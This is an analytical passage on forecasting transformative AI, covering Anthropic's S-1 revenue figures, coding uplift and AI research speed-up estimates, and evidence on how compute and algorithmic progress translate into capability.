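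Forecasters gained better data on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus, or S-1, for its planned share sale. The filing gave the first full public view of the company's finances (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* (Outlook India, 2026) reported that the registration had not yet taken effect, so Anthropic could not yet sell the shares. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, so outsiders can't check its revenue in the same way.

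The annual and half-year figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The second-quarter figure comes from *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) by Kahawatungu, a minor outlet, but is consistent with the half-year total. US rules require audited annual accounts in an IPO filing but allow unaudited accounts for part of a year.

| Period | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Audit |
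| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $41 million | – | Required |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4-fold | Required |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9-fold | Required |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 14-fold | Not required |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 14.7-fold | Not required |

The filing leaves the company's own annualized figure blank. Multiplying the second quarter by four gives $46 billion, close to the $47 billion that Anthropic had in May. The table below extends this from the middle of that quarter at four growth rates:

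| Yearly growth | Reaches $1 trillion | Reaches $100 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | October 2030 | June 2037 |
| 4.1-fold, the earlier assumption | July 2028 | October 2031 |
| 10-fold | September 2027 | September 2029 |
| 14.7-fold, the latest yearly growth | July 2027 | March 2029 |

At 4.1-fold annual growth, a single company's revenue would now reach $100 trillion two months earlier than in the December forecast. The date depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting revenue. Assuming 2-fold instead of 14.7-fold growth delays it by eight years, and both rates are plausible for some part of the next decade.

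The latest rate probably won't last. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that the prospectus warns growth could decline over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says growth already slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again in the fourth. The accounts also show how unstable a short trend can be. Second-quarter revenue was about 2.4 times first-quarter revenue, a pace that would produce 35-fold growth if it continued for a year.

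### Revenue as a measure of capability

Extending revenue by date assumes that AI will keep improving on schedule. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project tied revenue to capability instead. It found that the leading company's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

where R₀ and E₀ are today's revenue and index score. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, and use the formula to find the capability that this implies.

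If that guess is $1 trillion, revenue has to grow about 22-fold from $46 billion, which requires 20 more points. At 14 points a year, that would take about 17 months from May 2026, until October 2027. If a chip shortage halved the pace of progress, it would take twice as long. A forecaster who extrapolated the revenue trend by date alone would notice the shortage only after sales had slowed.

If the historical relationship held and the index rose 14 points a year, revenue would grow 8.6-fold annually. But the forecasters assume a current rate of only five- to sevenfold, because they think Anthropic's recent pace can't continue. This implies that each point on the index will soon add less revenue, or that the index will rise more slowly.

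The guess about the threshold is also weak. AI companies could earn $1 trillion from customer service and office software without being able to replace their own programmers. They could also build an Automated Coder and use it only internally, earning nothing from it directly. The simpler method's $100 trillion threshold has the same weakness, and comparing revenue with world output adds another. A company's revenue includes what it pays its suppliers, while national accounts count only the value each firm adds. AI revenue could therefore equal world output while other businesses still produced much of that output.

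Every fast-growing technology sector so far has eventually levelled off. The AI Futures Project thinks AI could be an exception because it can, in principle, do any kind of work. Anthropic's customer data partly support both views. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, already spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, so fewer than half are left to reach that level. But Kahawatungu reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. That spending could rise much further if AI can take over more of those customers' work, though their payrolls and other budgets still limit it.

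Revenue can also change while capability stays the same. A company can sell more of its existing model by moving chips from training to serving customers, and it can earn more by raising prices if customers stay. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025 and an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, so the economics of selling its models changed a great deal while the models were improving. The AI Futures formula can't separate these effects, and AI Futures allows for them by judgment.

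Competition could make revenue understate how much work AI does. If AI did work for which people would have earned $10 trillion, but competition cut the price to a tenth of that, AI companies would earn only $1 trillion. Low revenue is therefore poor evidence that AI is doing little work. High revenue is better evidence that AI is useful, though a forecaster would still need to know which jobs customers are paying it to do.

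## The speed-up of AI research as the decisive indicator

AI companies also use their own models to build better AI. This use matters more to forecasters than others, such as legal work, because it can speed up AI progress itself. If models make AI research faster, the next model arrives sooner, and time horizons, benchmark scores and revenue all rise more steeply than past data suggest.

Forecasters who leave out the speed-up of AI research will predict too late a date. Suppose a trend needs 30 more months to reach its threshold at the current pace, and after 12 months AI doubles that pace. The remaining 18 months of progress then take only nine, so the trend reaches the threshold after 21 months instead of 30.

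Davidson's takeoff model contains this loop, and AI companies now publish data on how strong it is. The speed-up should also be one of the first indicators to change, because companies use new models internally before they sell them, and faster research takes time to produce a better model and longer to affect the economy. However, the speed-up is very hard to measure, and researchers define it in several different ways.

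### Three kinds of speed-up

- Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it.
- The share of tasks automated is the fraction of research work that AI does, usually with a person checking it.
- The overall rate of progress is how quickly models improve, compared with an earlier period or with what people would achieve without AI.

A large speed-up in coding may raise the overall rate of progress by much less. If researchers spend half their time coding, and AI makes coding four times as fast but leaves the rest of their work unchanged, they get through the same work 1.6 times as fast.

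1. A 40-hour week now takes 20 hours of other work and five hours of coding. Researchers therefore work 1.6 times as fast.
2. They need compute to run experiments, and they have no more of it than before. If people supply a third of the research effort and compute supplies two-thirds, research speeds up by a factor of 1.6^(1/3), or about 1.17.
3. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, algorithms supply about 42% of the growth in effective compute. Improving them 17% faster makes overall progress about 7% faster.

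Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, overall progress would be only about 11% faster. The figure of half of researchers' time is invented, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published estimates close to the other figures. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

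The second step is the most open to dispute. If researchers can't make up for scarce compute at all, faster coding leaves them waiting for chips. If AI helps them choose better experiments, or reduces the compute each experiment needs, compute limits them less. Cunningham and colleagues describe the main attempt to estimate from data how far researchers can make up for scarce compute as inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of staff and compute, which would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

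### Forecasting from coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project started using coding uplift to forecast the Automated Coder. It now gives this method more weight than time horizons, because forecasters can judge more easily what uplift an Automated Coder would imply. The simple version of the model has three parameters. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the gain, which is uplift minus one, and assumes that it grows exponentially:

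T = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for today's uplift (u), five months for the doubling time of the gain (D), and 20 for the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives (U). The gain is the uplift minus one, so it has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from mid-August 2026. On these medians, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

He treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for today's uplift. From there, the gain has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings, or 44 months, and moves the date to April 2030. The table below also shows a starting uplift of 4, which Anthropic's staff have reported, and a faster doubling time.

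| Uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 5 months | Gain doubles every 3.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.04 | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The threshold matters much less. It is about 32 in the median case of the group's full model, and using 32 instead of 20 delays the predicted date by less than four months. With time horizons, by contrast, forecasters disagree about whether the threshold is even finite.

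Kokotajlo's doubling time depends heavily on Anthropic's staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Part of that jump came from Claude Mythos, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for it gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. He lengthened this to five months because researchers he respects thought the gain was growing more slowly.

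Staff probably overstate the gain, but the doubling time could still be right. If they always claim three times the true gain, the true gain still grew twelvefold. The doubling time would be wrong if they exaggerated more as they became more enthusiastic.

The 1.04 figure, from an experiment that began in August 2025, is also older than the forecast. If it reflects uplift in November 2025 and the gain has doubled every five months since, uplift would have been about 1.14 by August 2026, and the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2029.

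The full AI Futures Model uses today's uplift and its growth rate to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and it allows the doubling time to shorten as AI takes over more tasks. The simple version is easier to check because it makes near-term predictions. With Kokotajlo's medians, uplift should reach 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June 2027.

### METR's trials with developers

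The most direct way to measure uplift is to give people similar tasks with and without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this for METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks in established software projects. They randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

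The trial used AI tools from the first half of 2025, and the developers had only moderate experience with AI, so it is weak evidence about uplift in late 2026. But the developers' own estimates of how much AI helped were quite unreliable, which is a reason to distrust surveys.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits took 4% less, which correspond to uplifts of about 1.22 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals are consistent with no effect.

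METR considers the new results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI:

- Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour.
- Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.
- One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was banned.
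- Some worked on other things while an AI agent ran, so their recorded times mean less.

Most of these problems keep the tasks and people that benefit most from AI out of the data, so the true uplift is probably higher than METR measured. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much higher. In a separate METR survey from May 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The developers in the trials maintained open-source software and did not work at AI companies, where staff have earlier access to better models.

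### What the companies measure

Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true gain was probably somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a much smaller survey, of 16 staff, to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate entry-level research jobs.

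Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code. It says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because line counts measure quantity and not quality. Human review of the extra code has also become a bottleneck.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of tasks automated, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.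 Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did not reach AL5 in any area.

The index is hard to convert into a speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work and needed no supervision, people would have only the other 74% to do and would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up is smaller if people have to supervise the AI, and larger if AI also helps with the rest of the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

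Claude has improved fastest on a narrow task. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. However, the goal and the scoring are fixed in advance, and the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code is.

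METR ran a similar test using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and each further 1% took roughly 16 hours of human work. METR let six AI models try to improve an already highly optimised entry, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The two results are consistent if AI is very good at finding improvements that nobody has looked for yet. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, in response to the common observation that AI takes only the low-hanging fruit.

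Research also depends on choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude models what they would have done. A separate Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The first set makes the models look better because Anthropic picked moments when the human had made a mistake, so the improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either percentage alone.

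OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI chose the definition, collected the data and judged the result. Its agents' 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours seems low for a system that is supposed to handle several days' work.

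OpenAI's staff now use agents much more. A company chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. But spending measures use, not results, and Naam reads OpenAI's data on real research tasks as flat in 2026. Researchers may be giving agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some progress. Unless that is happening, the flat results are fairly strong evidence against a rapid speed-up.

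In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of their results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and authors may be hard on work that differs from their own. Still, the results match the companies' reports that AI is strong at carrying out experiments and weak at deciding which results are worth having.

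### Has overall progress doubled?

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In its November report, METR put Anthropic's pace at about twice its earlier rate.

The two findings are closer than they look because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it would achieve without AI, whereas METR compared the pace of progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If so, AI raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, which is still short of a doubling.

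Even so, estimates have risen quickly. thezvi reports that about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documents put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The team's surprise makes its result a little more credible.

METR's estimate is hard to reconcile with a tight limit on compute. If algorithms supply 42% of progress, as in the calculation above, AI would have to make them improve almost three times as fast to raise the overall pace to 1.8 times. If compute supplies two-thirds of research effort, researchers would then have to work about 24 times as fast, but Anthropic's staff claimed only a fourfold gain in the poll. Either compute limits research much less than the calculation assumes, or progress has not doubled. At the bottom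 of METR's range, an overall pace of 1.3 times, researchers would have to work about five times as fast, which is not far above the gain that staff claimed. The poll therefore fits a modest acceleration better than a doubling, unless AI is also saving a lot of compute.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition follows a small improvement around the loop:

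1. Researchers make algorithms 1% more efficient. This adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. Each extra point makes research x% more productive, so research effort rises by 0.065 × x%.
3. Each 1% of extra research effort eventually makes algorithms another 1% more efficient. This assumes that the historical ratio holds, since research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.

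The loop sustains itself if the improvement at the end is larger than the one at the start. That requires x to be at least 1/0.065, or about 15%.

To estimate x, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Studies from the time of the earlier model showed no clear uplift. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. An initial 1% improvement would lead to another of about 0.56%, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%, so the loop would amplify progress but not sustain itself.

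They think even 9% is probably too high, because staff exaggerate and engineering is only part of research. But x appears to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. With that estimate, their condition requires about 7% instead of 15%, and the 9% they observed would be enough. An estimate of 2.5-fold raises the requirement to about 18%. The calculation therefore can't show that the loop is too weak. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call it "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

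An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose a training run uses half its compute on one process and half on another, and AI can improve only the second. Even if AI cut the second process's compute to zero, the run would become only twice as efficient. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double in speed. Better algorithms may also depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones, so researchers might keep finding better algorithms that no company has enough compute to exploit.

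Another of their distinctions weakens the case for treating this speed-up as the decisive indicator. AI may become much better at the narrow skills that improve algorithms, such as making code run faster when results are easy to score, without improving as quickly at most other work. Progress on coding and mathematics would then accelerate while the economy grew at its usual pace. Coding uplift would therefore be a reasonable indicator for forecasting the Automated Coder, but forecasting Cotra's tenfold faster growth would require evidence that the gains were spreading to work that is harder to check.

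Transformative AI can arrive sooner even if the feedback loop in AI research never sustains itself, because companies are still adding chips and staff, and a loop that fades still makes each addition more productive. In METR's pilot study of August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is already most of the way to a doubling of the pace of progress, though it is based on capability scores rather than effective compute.

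### What outsiders could verify

The main objection to this indicator is that nearly all the data come from companies with a stake in the answer. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares, and investors may pay more for a company that can use its products to improve them. But it also has a reason to report a smaller speed-up, because its safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Based on METR's report, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Outsiders can't tell which incentive is stronger.

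METR's access to Anthropic only partly helps with this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company gave METR scores for unreleased models, estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help competitors accelerate. That is a reasonable argument for redacting methods, but a weaker one for redacting totals, such as how much a company spends on each kind of research input.

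Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish without giving away their methods:

- how fast their algorithms are improving, and how much compute they have used to train models since 2024
- how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI agents
- how many researchers and engineers they employ, by seniority
- what share of their technical advances AI produced

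Data on spending on AI agents would be especially useful, because Cunningham and colleagues found almost none. OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but not what the share was at the start, so the resulting share could be 1% or 50%.

Outsiders can do some checks without the companies' help. They can score public models, though companies may already be using better ones. They can estimate research spending from public filings and repeat METR's trials with developers who agree to finish every task. Public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun let them see whether AI can improve code that people have worked on for years.

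Other checks need people inside the companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could measure coding uplift in the same way at regular intervals and compare it with the values of 3 and 5 that Kokotajlo's medians imply for January and June 2027.

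## How stable is the link from compute to capability?

A forecast based on compute depends on each tenfold increase in compute improving models by roughly the same amount. If the next tenfold increase improves them half as much as the last, transformative AI will arrive later than forecast, even if companies build every data centre they have planned.

The link from effective compute to capability is stable partly by definition. Researchers measure the gain from better algorithms as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. They therefore count any surprise in capability as a change in algorithmic progress, so effective compute can't drift away from capability. Forecasters can only test narrower claims. There is fairly good evidence that more training compute improves models predictably when nothing else changes, but much weaker evidence that algorithms improve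 at a steady rate whatever happens to compute.

### What another factor of ten buys

Scaling laws provide the best evidence of a stable link. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a standard one:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, and E is the part of that error that no model can avoid. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so ten times as much compute lets a developer make N and D each about 3.2 times larger. If α and β were both 0.3, a value invented for this example, that would cut the avoidable error by 29%, and the next factor of ten would cut what remains by another 29%. A version of this law that also allows for better algorithms fits about 230 language models well, across a range of training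 compute that spans a factor of around 100 million.

Prediction error isn't what forecasters want to know, though. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, related compute to the kind of combined benchmark score behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They calculated the scores without using release dates or training compute, and still found that scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

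C = k × ln F + b

Here C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is the gain from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Estimating k separately from b required models that differed in compute but shared the same algorithms and data. Only three families had enough public data, all of them Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The estimates of k were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12.

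On this study's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A tenfold increase in compute adds between 0.28 and 0.46, depending on the slope, which is about a quarter to a little under half of the gap between the two models. This pattern is useful, but it comes from twelve models made by one company.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that the ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. The group sets the line using the best current score, which was 161 when it last updated the model, and the current growth of 15 points a year. Nobody has measured whether the relationship stays linear at much higher scores, and the group's forecasters have begun to doubt that a single figure for training compute determines capability.

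Uncertainty about the slope matters less than it seems, as long as present trends continue. The table below gives estimates of how long it would take to get from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon to one of 2,000 hours, a working year. The estimates use a formula from Ho and colleagues (2025), fitted to models from 2025 and earlier, that converts capability scores into time horizons. They assume training compute grows fivefold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for leading language models since 2020.

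| Family used for the slope | Gain in time horizon from ten times the compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to a 2,000-hour horizon | Years if training compute stops growing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 | 5.5-fold | 4-fold | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| LLaMA | 4.6-fold | 5-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 2.8-fold | 20-fold | 2.5 | 3.9 |

The three waits are nearly the same while compute keeps growing, because the errors offset each other. If compute adds less capability than forecasters thought, algorithms must have contributed more to past progress. The waits diverge once training compute stops growing, because the forecast then depends entirely on algorithms. Even those figures assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace without larger training runs.

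### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Researchers mostly infer algorithmic progress from existing models. Some track how the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls over time. Others, including Ho and colleagues in 2025, fit a statistical model that attributes to algorithms any improvement compute can't explain. Among leading models, this unexplained improvement, b, rose by about 0.30 a year. Dividing that by 0.168, the average slope of score against log compute, and taking the exponential shows that the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year.

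Ho and colleagues (2024) used text-prediction scores from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the reduction between 2023 and 2025 at 16- to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year.

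| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark scores | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | Review of earlier estimates | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach each score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 for the following year |

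The ranges are so wide that most of these estimates are compatible. Recalculating the 2024 estimate with newer data widened its range to 1.5–64-fold.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early models can reach an easy target with more compute, so better algorithms seem to have added little, but they might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, so nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms. Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier, which had become an easy target by 2019. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, measured rates of algorithmic progress differ by about a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

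The developers with the most compute may also have the best algorithms. The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time, so it is hard to separate the two advantages. Epoch AI acknowledges in its review that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

MIRI's figure also differs because it measures catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute a developer needs to match what somebody has already achieved. For each score, MIRI tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median fall across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. The figure can help forecasters estimate how soon other companies will follow the first one to build transformative AI, but it is a poor guide to when the first one will succeed, because that company has no stronger model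 to learn from. Later models may also have had more training on questions like those in the benchmarks, which would exaggerate the gain.

### Data and imitation

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. One example is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests a rough breakdown:

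- cheaper hardware, 6-fold
- better learning algorithms, 5-fold
- software tuned to the chips, 2.5-fold
- better data, 8-fold

GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat learned from curated educational text. The four factors are guesses, and their author says they have no experience training language models. The factors still show why the distinction matters, because some of these gains have a ceiling. For example, a program cannot use more than 100% of a chip. The same essay estimates that learning algorithms have probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. That estimate excludes the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and one correction to how developers scaled it.

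Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, inflates estimates of algorithmic progress further. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. As an invented example, suppose a company trains a large model with 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a distilled copy that performs equally well. If researchers count only the copy's training compute, algorithms appear 100 times more efficient, although the company used slightly more compute in total. Multiplying the company's compute by 100 to get its effective compute would be a mistake, because distilling another copy with 10²⁶ FLOP would not match the result of a 10²⁸ FLOP training run.

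Distillation probably doesn't explain everything, since Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate and still got a sixfold figure. However, excluding those models does not remove the effect of better data.

### Gains that only appear at scale

Earlier work had found that language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from that period by experiment instead of inferring progress from past models. They trained small models with and without the innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most of the changes they tested cut the compute needed by less than half. The savings also overlapped, so one set of improvements that would have cut compute 21.7-fold if the individual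 savings had multiplied cut it only 7.9-fold.

They then compared Transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loose error target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. When they extrapolated these results to the compute that developers used in 2023, the switch to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling together made up 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. Chinchilla scaling is a 2022 correction to how developers divide extra compute between a larger model and more data.

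If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the gains attributed to algorithmic progress came from using more compute. Suppose the Transformer is ten times as efficient as the LSTM at one scale and a hundred times as efficient at a much larger one. A researcher who assumes that efficiency gains depend on time rather than scale would record another tenfold of algorithmic progress as training runs grew, even if neither design had improved.

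A slowdown in compute could therefore slow progress in two ways, because training runs would grow more slowly and existing algorithms would yield less of their potential. Cotra's method misses this effect because it assumes the compute requirement halves on schedule regardless of how much developers spend.

However, this result is extrapolated from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP to training runs about 100,000 times larger. The experiments also left out training after the main run and didn't test better data. Epoch AI's review adds that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. The experiments are good evidence that algorithmic progress depends partly on scale, but they only weakly indicate how much.

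### The break in 2024

In autumn 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so they use much more test-time compute.

Ho and colleagues (2025) found that the best score on their capability measure began rising faster in April 2024, at 0.69 a year instead of 0.35. This could be a false alarm, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. But METR's time horizons began growing faster that same year, and every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The April date is a few months before the first of these models, so reasoning may not fully explain the acceleration.

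Capability can rise substantially without a larger training run. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier, yet it scored 2.65 to GPT-4.5's 2.09. At the average slope from the LLaMA models, closing that gap by scale alone would have taken about 28 times as much compute. GPT-5 also performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain in compute efficiency in one month is equivalent to about 240 million-fold a year, which Epoch AI's review rightly treats as an outlier.

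Reasoning models seem to have been a product of scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of effort, and the technique worked well only once developers had much larger models to apply it to. But this doesn't make the compute forecast reliable, because a scaling law can't show in advance that a new technique will start to work at a particular size, or how much it will add. Epoch AI's review estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. GATE, for comparison, assumes that models need 100 times the test-time compute to gain that much.

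The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that test-time compute is an expensive way to sustain progress, because a company trains a model once but pays for the extra computation on every answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs $100 million, each answer costs one cent, and using ten times as much of either kind of compute would improve the model equally. Ten times the training compute costs an extra $900 million once. Ten times the test-time compute costs an extra nine cents per answer, so the test-time option is cheaper until the model has given ten billion answers.

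Ord's objection is weaker if the cost of each answer falls quickly. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. But this mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper. Companies that use ever more test-time compute to reach new capabilities still need enough chips, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warns that supply may soon fall short, particularly for agents that work with long documents and histories.

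The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on what a company chooses to train. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI score and a record score on a mathematics version of the index, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points, or about two and a half months of progress, on the software engineering version. Someone forecasting the Automated Coder from the overall index would have overrated Astra.

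### FLOP and the capacity to run agents

FLOP counts have also become a worse measure of how much work the world's chips can do. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

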